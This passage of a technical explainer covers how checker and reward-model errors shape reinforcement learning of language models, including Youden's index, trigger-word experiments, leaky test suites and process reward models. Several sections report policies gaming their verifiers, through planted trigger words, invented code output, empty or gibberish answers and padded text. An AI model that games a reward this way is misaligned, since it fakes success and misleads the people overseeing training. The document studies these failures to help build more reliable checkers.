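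Huang and colleagues tested 13 types of manipulated response on 471 problems and got very different figures. They published rates for six representative types, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the responses of each type. The two studies used different test responses and grading set-ups, so neither figure describes the model in general. Specialization in mathematics didn't help, as Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 18.9% of the responses containing only empty symbols, compared with 0.4% for the general model of the same size. The most resistant verifiers were *discriminative* ones, which output a verdict directly. *Generative* verifiers write out their reasoning first, and a misleading response can steer that reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges may do better, but a designer can find out only by testing the judge with the prompt that training will use.

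### Youden's index

A single number can summarize both error rates. Assume for now that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether a response is right. A right response then earns 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong response earns 1 with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The gap between their expected rewards is *Youden's index*:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

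J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a checker that accepts everything or decides by coin toss. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

On the pens problem, the digits-only checker accepts two of the three right final answers and rejects the wrong one, so its J is 0.67. If the designer wants sound working instead, the checker's J is 0, because it accepts one of the two sound solutions (A but not D) and one of the two unsound ones (C but not B). Four solutions are far too few to estimate J, but they show that a checker can be informative about one goal and useless for another.

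For a more realistic comparison, Gupta and Joshi take error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J is 0.896. A model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J is 0.502.

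Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average gap in advantage is J/σ. The table applies this to the two checkers, assuming large groups.

| | Perfect checker | Rule checker | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Advantage gap when half the responses are right | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| Advantage gap when a tenth are right | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
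| Share of rewarded responses that are right when a tenth are right | 100% | 100% | 22% |

On the harder problem, the model verifier gives most of the reward to wrong responses, so a rare success hardly stands out as it should.

### What the theory predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly. In their simplified model of GRPO, $p$ changes over training at the rate

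$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. At zero, training has no systematic direction and the policy only drifts. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. A policy that never finds a right answer has $p = 1$ and doesn't move, however good the checker is.

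In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only slows training. Rad and colleagues tested the threshold at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and corrupting the rewards by known amounts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

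But training runs are finite, so a policy that learns more slowly may never catch up. A penalty for drifting from the reference model also makes the policy settle at a lower accuracy that depends on J. False positives can also do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the Python policy reached a pass rate of 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

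The formula suggests one reason. When most responses are wrong, false positives shrink the advantage gap more than false negatives do. Suppose one checker's only error is to reject 30% of right responses, and another's is to accept 30% of wrong ones, so both have a J of 0.7. If a tenth of the responses are right, the advantage gap is 2.74 with the first checker and 1.45 with the second. If nine tenths are right, the two values swap. The Python policy failed most of its problems even with clean rewards, so false positives should have hurt it more.

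Some results don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower progress. Some Qwen models improved when trained on random rewards, for which J is zero, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the checker works.

### Errors that the policy can learn

The theory's main assumption is that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. Such errors are *random*: the checker might reject one right answer in ten, whatever the answer looks like. A *systematic* error depends on some other property of the problem or the response. The digits-only checker rejects "six pounds" every time, and a policy can adapt by writing digits. If a systematic error is a false positive, the policy can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts.

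In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on problems whose right answers they knew. They trained the open models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO with four responses per problem. They started with an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table gives each trained model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems, as a percentage.

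| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

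The random errors did limited damage to Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. The layout error barely mattered because the models switched to other layouts. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False negatives do more harm when the policy can't avoid them by changing how it answers. For example, if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no signal on that subject.

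The two planted words had such different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", the models opened politely and then solved most problems properly. Almost every response earned a reward, so there was little left to learn from and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, and training reinforced this.

The "python" result also shows where J fails. This checker never rejected a right answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J couldn't fall below zero. The theory therefore predicted aimless drift at worst, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. If 5% of wrong responses had initially contained the word, J would have started at 0.95.

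Egashira and colleagues proposed a better predictor. For a trigger $t$, take all the sampled responses $S_t$ that contain it, calculate the advantage $A^*$ that each would have received from a perfect checker, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i.$$

This *conditional advantage* is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. The team then trained separate models with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. Among common phrases, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau because the habit they encouraged was compatible with right answers.

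How often a phrase appeared in the initial responses also mattered. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses, and the model ended with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% and became rarer as the policy learned to solve the problems, and that model ended with a true reward of 0.89.

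The average reward for a wrong response also matters. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit the word and trained almost normally, probably because a wrong response containing it earned 0.5 on average while a right answer earned 1. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

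Lowering the checker's overall error rate can even make training results worse. The checker that accepted nearby answers treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the team removed the half of the accepted range on one side of the correct answer, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the policies ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction.

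Egashira and colleagues planted triggers that work on every problem, but a real checker's errors may be harder to find. A judge that accepts content-free responses is similar to a checker with planted triggers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became a single stock phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit nothing.

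### A trial with real test suites

A test suite with gaps accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are systematic. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested whether training on such a suite does any harm. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

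One group of models trained with the original tests as the reward, and another trained with only the extra tests. Both groups used the same base model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), 250 training tasks, settings and amount of computation. Each group had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before the data existed.

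Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups on tasks held out of training. Models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful loss, and the upper bound was 0.75. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had no visible effect on ability. Any bias from scoring with the extra tests should have favoured the group trained on them, which makes the small gap more convincing.

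Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute, and it predicted on which tasks training would later reward such programs. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty.

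A program that fails the extra tests isn't necessarily wrong, because those tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded cases under written rules, with people settling the disputed ones. About 48% contained real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The same check on two other model families gave 45% and 63%. This part of the study was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the comparison of the two groups. Still, roughly half of the apparent false positives came from faults in the extra tests, so a designer who assumed those tests were correct would have overestimated the problem by a factor of two.

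Rewards for these programs didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to look for gaps in the tests. One likely reason is that a wrong program passes the tests for only one task, so a policy can't reuse it the way it could reuse "python" in every sum.

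Experiments on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can show that leaky tests don't always do damage and that an audit can find the leaks in advance, but not that a stronger policy wouldn't exploit them. Small models can exploit an easy error, as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen did, but a more capable model could find errors that they never reach. Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of one verifier that accepted 23.6% of empty responses, and suspected that their 7-billion-parameter policy was too weak to discover the flaw. Four hundred steps is also short compared with the 10,400 updates that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. Zhang's result supports running the audit for a large model, but it doesn't justify skipping better tests.

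### Adding a model to a rule checker

Rule checkers reject too many answers and model verifiers accept too many, so one option is to combine them. Huang and colleagues used the rule checker first and had a small language model review only the answers the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule checker alone, but training took 25.7% longer. On science questions, where the rules miss more right answers, training with another hybrid gave a score of 45.0%, compared with 41.4% with the rules alone.

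They then fine-tuned the small model to grade more accurately. Its precision and recall improved on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training steps the policy began to produce single symbols and long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted as correct. The training reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. A discriminative verifier in the same role showed no sign of being exploited, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

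Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone where they have both high precision and high recall, a hybrid where rules miss too many right answers, and a discriminative model in preference to a generative one. J helps to decide between the first two. If the rule checker accepts no wrong answers, adding a model verifier changes J by

$$\Delta J = \text{FNR}_{\text{rule}}\,(1 - \text{FNR}_{\text{model}}) - \text{FPR}_{\text{model}},$$

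assuming that the model's error rates are the same on the answers the rules rejected. With the MATH-500 figures, the model would rescue 8.7% of right answers but let in 33.6% of wrong ones, and J would drop from 0.896 to 0.647. If the rules had a recall of only 47%, as one checker did on science questions, the same model would raise J from 0.47 to 0.58.

The calculation may help explain why results differ. When Cai and colleagues also had a small model review rejected answers, average scores fell for three of four policies compared with using the rules alone. Using a model as the only judge was worse for all four. Llama-3.2-3B finished at 8.7%, below the 12.6% it scored before training.

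Cai and colleagues had more success when they used the reviews to estimate the false-negative rate and then adjusted the training update. The simplest adjustment replaces each reward $r$ with $(r - \text{FPR})/J$. With the MATH-500 model verifier, an accepted response would earn 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67, so the average reward would be 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it standardizes the rewards within each group, so they applied their corrections without that step. A version that needs only the false-negative rate beat the rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average across the four policies. The corrections rest on the assumption that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of them against an error that the policy could exploit.

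### Measuring and repairing a checker

Published error rates vary so much with the task and settings that a designer should measure the checker's error rates directly. The designer first samples responses from the policy to be trained, using the kinds of problem it will be trained on, and runs the checker on those responses. People then label a random sample of the accepted responses and another of the rejected ones, preferably without seeing the checker's verdicts.

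Suppose the checker accepts 6,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label 200 from each group. They find 4 wrong responses among the accepted ones and 40 right ones among the rejected. Scaled up to all 10,000 responses, that is about 120 false positives and 800 false negatives.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,880 | 120 |
| Rejected | 800 | 3,200 |

The false-negative rate is 800/6,680, or 12.0%. The false-positive rate is 120/3,320, or 3.6%, and J is 0.84. People easily confuse the false-negative rate with the share of rejected responses that turned out to be right, which is 20%.

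Two hundred labels leave considerable uncertainty about rare errors. In this example, four mistakes in 200 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1.5% to 9%. Even if no mistakes were found, up to about 1.5% of the accepted responses could be wrong. Spreading the labels over many problems also helps, because a checker that misreads one answer to a problem will often misread the others. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between rule-checker failures on eight responses to the same problem. At that level, 200 labels from 25 problems provide about as much information as 42 from separate problems, although differences in difficulty may account for part of the correlation.

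The designer should then calculate both rates for each type of task and answer, such as whole numbers, fractions, units and written-out words, because an acceptable average can hide a subject in which the checker rejects everything. The designer should also read the false positives individually to find what they have in common. A shared feature that appears often and goes with wrong answers caused the collapse in the decimal sums, and the designer can estimate the conditional advantage of such a feature from the hand labels. A model verifier also needs a separate test on blank, irrelevant and meaningless responses, because random samples may contain none.

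Faults in answer extraction, punctuation and units, along with wrong reference answers, are the easiest to fix, so repairs should start there. For code, an audit like Zhang's identifies the tasks that most need better tests. Fixing the 18 worst test suites in that audit removed about half of the false positives. Anyone adding tests should first run them on a solution known to be correct.

The designer then draws and labels new responses, because each repair can introduce errors and a checker can become less reliable as the policy improves. Cai and colleagues update their estimate of false negatives during training by sending a small random share of rejections to a second verifier. If it reviews 10% of the rejections and overturns 8, the estimate is 80 false negatives. For the pens problem, a repair that accepts number words would give D its reward, and the next round of labels should include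 a response that ends in "sixty pounds".

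## Scoring individual steps

Even a perfect checker of final answers gives solution C full reward. Catching the wrong full price in C requires a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps. The designer of a PRM must first decide what those scores mean.

### What a step score means

A step score can measure *correctness*, which is whether the step is true and follows from what came before. It can also measure *value*, the chance of reaching a right answer from that point, or *progress*, which is how much the step changed the value and is also called the step's advantage.

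Suppose a designer stops at several points in the pens problem, samples eight continuations from each and counts how many give 6 as the final answer. Five of the eight do when sampled from the problem alone, and six do after "4 groups". Seven do after the correct full price of £8, but only one does after C's full price of £6.

| Step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C: 4 groups | yes | 6/8 | +1/8 |
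| A: full price £8 | yes | 7/8 | +1/8 |
| C: full price £6 | no | 1/8 | −5/8 |
| C: final answer 6, no discount | no | 8/8 | +7/8 |

Correctness and progress scores match on C's second step but differ on its third. The third step mistakenly leaves out the discount, but it earns the highest progress score in the table because it produces the number in the answer key. The two scores can also differ on correct steps. "Twelve is more than three" is true but doesn't advance the solution, and on a hard problem a correct first step can have a value near zero because the policy usually fails later.

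Many datasets don't specify whether their step labels measure correctness or value, or they mix the two. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The first criterion concerns correctness, and the second concerns value, meaning whether the solution can still succeed from that step. Liu and colleagues describe two PRMs, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that avoid this problem by scoring correctness and value separately. In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang likewise warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number called "credit". Separate scores are useful because a tutoring program needs correctness scores, while a program that chooses which partial solution to extend needs value scores.

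### Cutting a solution into steps

The simplest way to find the steps is to split the text at blank lines. This takes no extra work, but the steps then depend on how the policy lays out its text. If "4 × 2 = 6, so the pens cost £6" is one paragraph in C, C's last two steps become one. Continuations can then start only before the mistake or after the final answer, so the data do not include the drop to 1/8.

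Explicit markers give a designer more control over where steps begin and end. The designer can require the policy to number its steps, and an agent's actions already divide its work into steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, and treats each search, piece of reasoning or answer as a step.

Other methods try to split solutions where the meaning changes. Liu and colleagues list one that splits where the model's confidence changes, two that merge neighbouring steps, and StepWiser, which uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to do the splitting. A segment that contains one complete inference is easier to label, because the annotator doesn't have to judge half a calculation. Solutions must be segmented the same way when the PRM is used as when it was trained, or it will score units unlike those it learned from.

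### Labels from people

The best-known human dataset is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to competition mathematics problems. After the researchers removed quality-control items and steps that annotators couldn't finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Each label is −1, 0 or 1. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) treats 0 as a step that has no errors but isn't the best way forward. On that reading, the labels partly reflect progress as well as correctness.

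For most of the project, the researchers ranked solutions with their current best PRM and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. These mistakes are the most useful to label because the PRM had failed to catch them, and small experiments suggested that the method improved the result. The method also meant that annotators saw relatively few lucky solutions like C.

*DeepSeekMath* later reported that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, though this figure is unconfirmed. The filtered dataset has about 11 labels per solution, so if one label in five were wrong at random, fewer than one solution in ten would have all its labels correct. Real errors probably cluster on the hard solutions, which would leave more of the easy ones without errors. It is worth relabeling a sample before training on the dataset.

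### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so several groups replaced them with the counting method from the pens example. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, two methods from 2024, apply it. A language model called the *completer* receives the problem and the first few steps, and continues to a final answer. It does this several times, and the share of right answers estimates the value at that point, so a person has to supply only the answer key.

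Eight attempts give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 6/8, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15.$$

Progress is harder to measure, because it is the difference between two such estimates. The first step of the pens problem appears to raise the success rate by 0.125, with a standard error of 0.23, so the data can't show whether the step helped. Reducing the standard error to half the apparent gain would take over 100 continuations at each point. C's wrong price is easier to detect because it lowers the rate by 0.625, more than three times its standard error.

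Designers often turn the count into a yes-or-no label. When Alibaba's Qwen team built its PRMs, it labeled a step correct if any of its eight continuations succeeded (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). Under this rule, C's wrong price counts as correct because one continuation reached 6. That continuation may have corrected the mistake, or it may have left out the discount as C did. If each continuation after the mistake has a 1/8 chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed about two-thirds of the time.

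The same rule can fail in the opposite direction on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations will fail about two-thirds of the time, and the step will be labeled wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that both errors depend on the completer. A wrong step can be labeled correct if the completer repairs the mistake, and a correct step can be labeled wrong if the completer makes mistakes later. Replacing the completer can therefore change the labels on the same solution.

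Raising the threshold to, say, four successes would catch C's error. But when the Qwen team tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, higher thresholds produced worse PRMs. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that steps labelled good because of very few successes behaved like steps with reversed labels and harmed training, which seems to favour a higher threshold. The findings are compatible if a higher threshold catches some errors but mislabels even more correct steps on hard problems. A designer could then leave steps with one or two successes out of the training data instead of labelling them right or wrong, though neither experiment tests this in mathematics.

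Another option is to label steps by progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the success rate after each step with the rate just before it. C's wrong price cuts the rate to a sixth of its earlier value, so a rule of this kind can reject it. The first step has no earlier step to compare with, so the method requires it to have a success rate of at least 0.5. When people checked 450 of the step labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%. The task was writing tests that expose bugs in programs, so the error rate may differ for mathematics.

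Continuations also take a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that running eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs, or roughly 83 seconds of GPU time per step. OmegaPRM tests fewer points by using binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It runs continuations from the middle of the solution, then searches the second half if any of them succeeds and the first half if none does. A 16-step solution then needs four tests instead of 16. The search assumes that continuations stop succeeding once the solution goes wrong, so a single lucky success after the error can send it into the wrong half.

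### Judges, and agreement as a filter

A judge can read the solution and name the first wrong step without any continuations. Its labels don't depend on how the solution might end, so they are closer to correctness than to value. The Qwen team compared these labels with those from other sources by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human experts marked the first error. The scores below are F1 scores, which here combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. The grade-school problems come from GSM8K, and the olympiad-level ones from Omni-MATH.

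| Source of labels | Solutions | Grade-school problems | Olympiad-level problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they used the same solutions. The PRM trained on continuations did better on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. It recognized 91% of flawless solutions to grade-school problems, but only 41% of those to problems in OlympiadBench, another olympiad-level set. The PRM trained on the judge's labels recognized 99% and 97%. This pattern would be expected if correct steps on hard problems had been labelled wrong because their continuations failed. The human labels gave the best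 average with the least data, although they came from different solutions.

The order reversed when the team had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions and judged the choice by its final answer. The continuation-trained model did slightly better than the others, probably because this test counts a lucky solution like C as a success.

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a PRM trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With the filtered data, training on yes-or-no labels was clearly better than training on the raw success rates, though the choice had made little difference with unfiltered data. Training on raw rates would teach the PRM to score "4 groups" at 0.75 and £8 at 0.875, even though both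 steps are correct.

Requiring agreement removes useful training examples, such as solution C. Under the continuation rule, C has no error because each of its steps has at least one success, but a competent judge objects to the second step. The filter therefore discards C, and the PRM is never trained on the kind of solution that made step scores attractive.

It can still learn to recognize such errors from solutions with wrong answers, where both methods detect them. ProcessBench contains 259 olympiad-level solutions that reach the right answer but include a flawed step. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which was trained with the filter, located the error in 56% of them. The PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 28%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 1%.

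Steps are also harder for judges and people to label when a model corrects itself. Labelling every step after the first error as wrong makes sense for C, but a long chain of thought may contain "wait, 4 times 2 is 8" and then continue correctly. One remedy is to tell the judge to mark the steps that build on an error as wrong until the solution corrects it.

### Finding the weakest link

All of these methods produce step labels before training starts. A PRM can also learn from final answers alone if the designer supplies a rule that connects the steps to the result. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that a solution is right if and only if every step is right.

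Their PRM reads the solution and outputs, after each step $t$, a probability $p_t$ that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how much more. Training adjusts the PRM so that $\hat p$ approaches 1 for solutions with a wrong final answer and 0 for the rest.

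Solution B fails only at the discount. If the PRM currently outputs error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for its steps, then with $\alpha = 1$ the weights are 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, and $\hat p$ is 0.54. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the last step gets 95% of the weight and $\hat p$ is 0.87. Because B's answer is wrong, training raises all three probabilities in proportion to their weights, which wrongly raises the one for "4 groups". That step also appears in solution A, whose answer is right, so training on A lowers it again. Over many solutions, only steps that repeatedly appear in failed solutions should keep high error probabilities.

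Jia and colleagues tried using the largest $p_t$ as the prediction, which seems more natural because a single bad step can ruin a solution. The PRM then gave a meaningful output only after the last step, when it had read the whole solution and could predict the result without locating the bad step. The weighted average prevents this by giving every step some of the responsibility. They prove that a low enough temperature $\alpha$ leads to correct step scores under their assumptions, but in practice higher values worked better on hard problems.

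With the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and Math-Shepherd's solutions, Jia and colleagues reached an average of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 from training on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels and 38.1 from the best rival method that needs no human step labels. Their method also needs no continuations, but it does rely on some step labels, because the team chose $\alpha$ using one of the four ProcessBench sets. Its score is well below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels.

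Part of that gap may come from lucky answers. C's final answer is right, so training treats all its steps as sound and lowers the error probability assigned to the £6 price. The opposite happens to D if the checker accepts only digits. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues used PRM800K to label each solution by whether its steps were right. With these cleaner whole-solution labels, the method performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on every step label. A designer who can identify lucky solutions may therefore not need to know where each one went wrong.

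### Tying each step to the result

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also connect steps to the result, but they multiply probabilities instead of averaging them. Their method, *conditional reward modelling*, defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The PRM outputs $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters a wrong state, given that no earlier step has. The probability of still being on course after step $t$ is then

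$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big),$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$. The step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, where $T$ is the last step, so together they account exactly for the predicted chance of success.

Suppose the PRM outputs 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 for solution B. The chance of success is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.09. The rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −2.30, so nearly all the penalty falls on the discount. The second step's output is the probability that this step went wrong, assuming the first was sound, whereas an ordinary PRM might give the second step a low score because the first looked doubtful.

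Training raises $S(T)$ for solutions with a right answer and lowers it for solutions with a wrong answer. For the latter, it also raises the probability that the first wrong state occurred at the labeled position. For B, that probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.81. The labels came from the Math-Shepherd data, so the method still depends on continuations.

The accuracy of a process reward model (PRM) depends heavily on whether its training data marks where errors occur. In one test, the PRM chose one of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Its accuracy was 38.2% when training used no error positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. A tenth of the positions thus gave just over half of the improvement, and a designer could afford to have people check that many.

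Zhang, Shan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the step rewards, without an answer key. It solved 77.8% of MATH-500, compared with 71.6% and 76.2% for policies trained with an ordinary PRM and a checker of final answers, respectively. The policy trained with the ordinary PRM received rising rewards for long, repetitive text while its accuracy fell. Conditional reward modelling never gives a step a reward above zero, so padding can't raise a solution's total. This may help explain why the policy trained with it didn't learn to pad.

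None of this helps with C. It reached the right answer, so by definition it never entered a wrong state, and training raises the scores of all its steps. Conditional reward modelling defines step scores precisely, but they measure something closer to value than to correctness.

### Numbers or written critiques

The PRMs described so far output a number directly. A *generative* PRM first writes a critique, such as "four groups at £2 cost £8, so £6 is wrong". Liu and colleagues describe several. ThinkPRM learns from long written verifications, and GenPRM can run code to check a calculation. StepWiser learns to judge progress through reinforcement learning, using labels based on the change in success rate.

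A model that can solve problems isn't necessarily a good critic. The table shows average ProcessBench scores for two models already trained for mathematics, first when prompted to write critiques and then after the Qwen team had trained them to output step scores.

| Starting model | Prompted critic | Trained to output numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 78.3 |

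This comparison is better evidence about training than about critiques, because only the versions that output numbers had been trained on the task. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, beat all of them with a score of 87.9 when prompted to act as a critic. The general 72-billion-parameter model that labelled Qwen's data scored only 61.2, less than the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on its filtered labels. Discarding the labels that continuations contradicted presumably removed many of the larger model's mistakes.

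Liu and colleagues conclude that, when both start from the same model, critique-writing reward models typically outperform number-output ones in some reasoning settings, especially when the task is to choose among finished solutions. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some of those in PRM800K. The number-output PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the critique-writing one was more robust. This favours critique-writing PRMs when a designer has to rely on continuations to label steps.

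The advantage didn't extend to all subjects. Outside mathematics, the critique-writing PRM got worse as solutions grew longer. It was trained on critiques written by a judge, keeping only those whose verdicts matched the step labels. The judge's verdicts matched less often on long solutions, so filtering left proportionately fewer of these in the training data. A designer who filters critiques this way can check for this shift by comparing solution lengths before and after.

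Critiques are also slower, because a critic has to generate text for each solution, whereas a number-output PRM scores every step in a single pass. An update of the size used for R1-Zero would have to wait for 512 critiques.

A strong critic can instead label the training data once, and a PRM that needs less compute can learn from those labels and score steps while the policy trains. *PRO-Step* does this with QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the critic. When the researchers labelled the steps of 50 solutions, they agreed with 84% of the critic's labels. The PRM can also learn the critic's mistakes, so it is worth reading a sample of the critiques before training.

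## Testing a learned reward model before training with it

A designer can test a reward model in three ways before training a policy against it, since reading a sample of its critiques won't reveal every mistake it has learned. The easiest test measures its accuracy on examples that people have labelled. A more demanding test edits solutions and checks that the score falls when an edit adds an error but stays the same when only the wording changes. The most demanding test is a short training run against the reward model, tracking the policy's true accuracy alongside its score.

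### Accuracy on labelled examples

The usual test for a PRM is to find the first mistake in a solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems from four mathematics datasets, and experts labelled the first mistake in each solution, if there was one. The PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below a threshold, often 0.5, or "no error" if none does. The answer is correct if it matches the experts' label. For the pens problem, the correct answer is step 3 for B, step 2 for C and "no error" for A and D.

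The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}.$$

A PRM that never flags an error would judge half of the solutions to the pens problem correctly, but its F1 score would be 0. A PRM that accepts 95% of correct solutions and locates 40% of the errors scores 56, well below the ordinary average of 67.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies and stays close to the lower one, so a PRM can't make up for missed errors by approving nearly everything.

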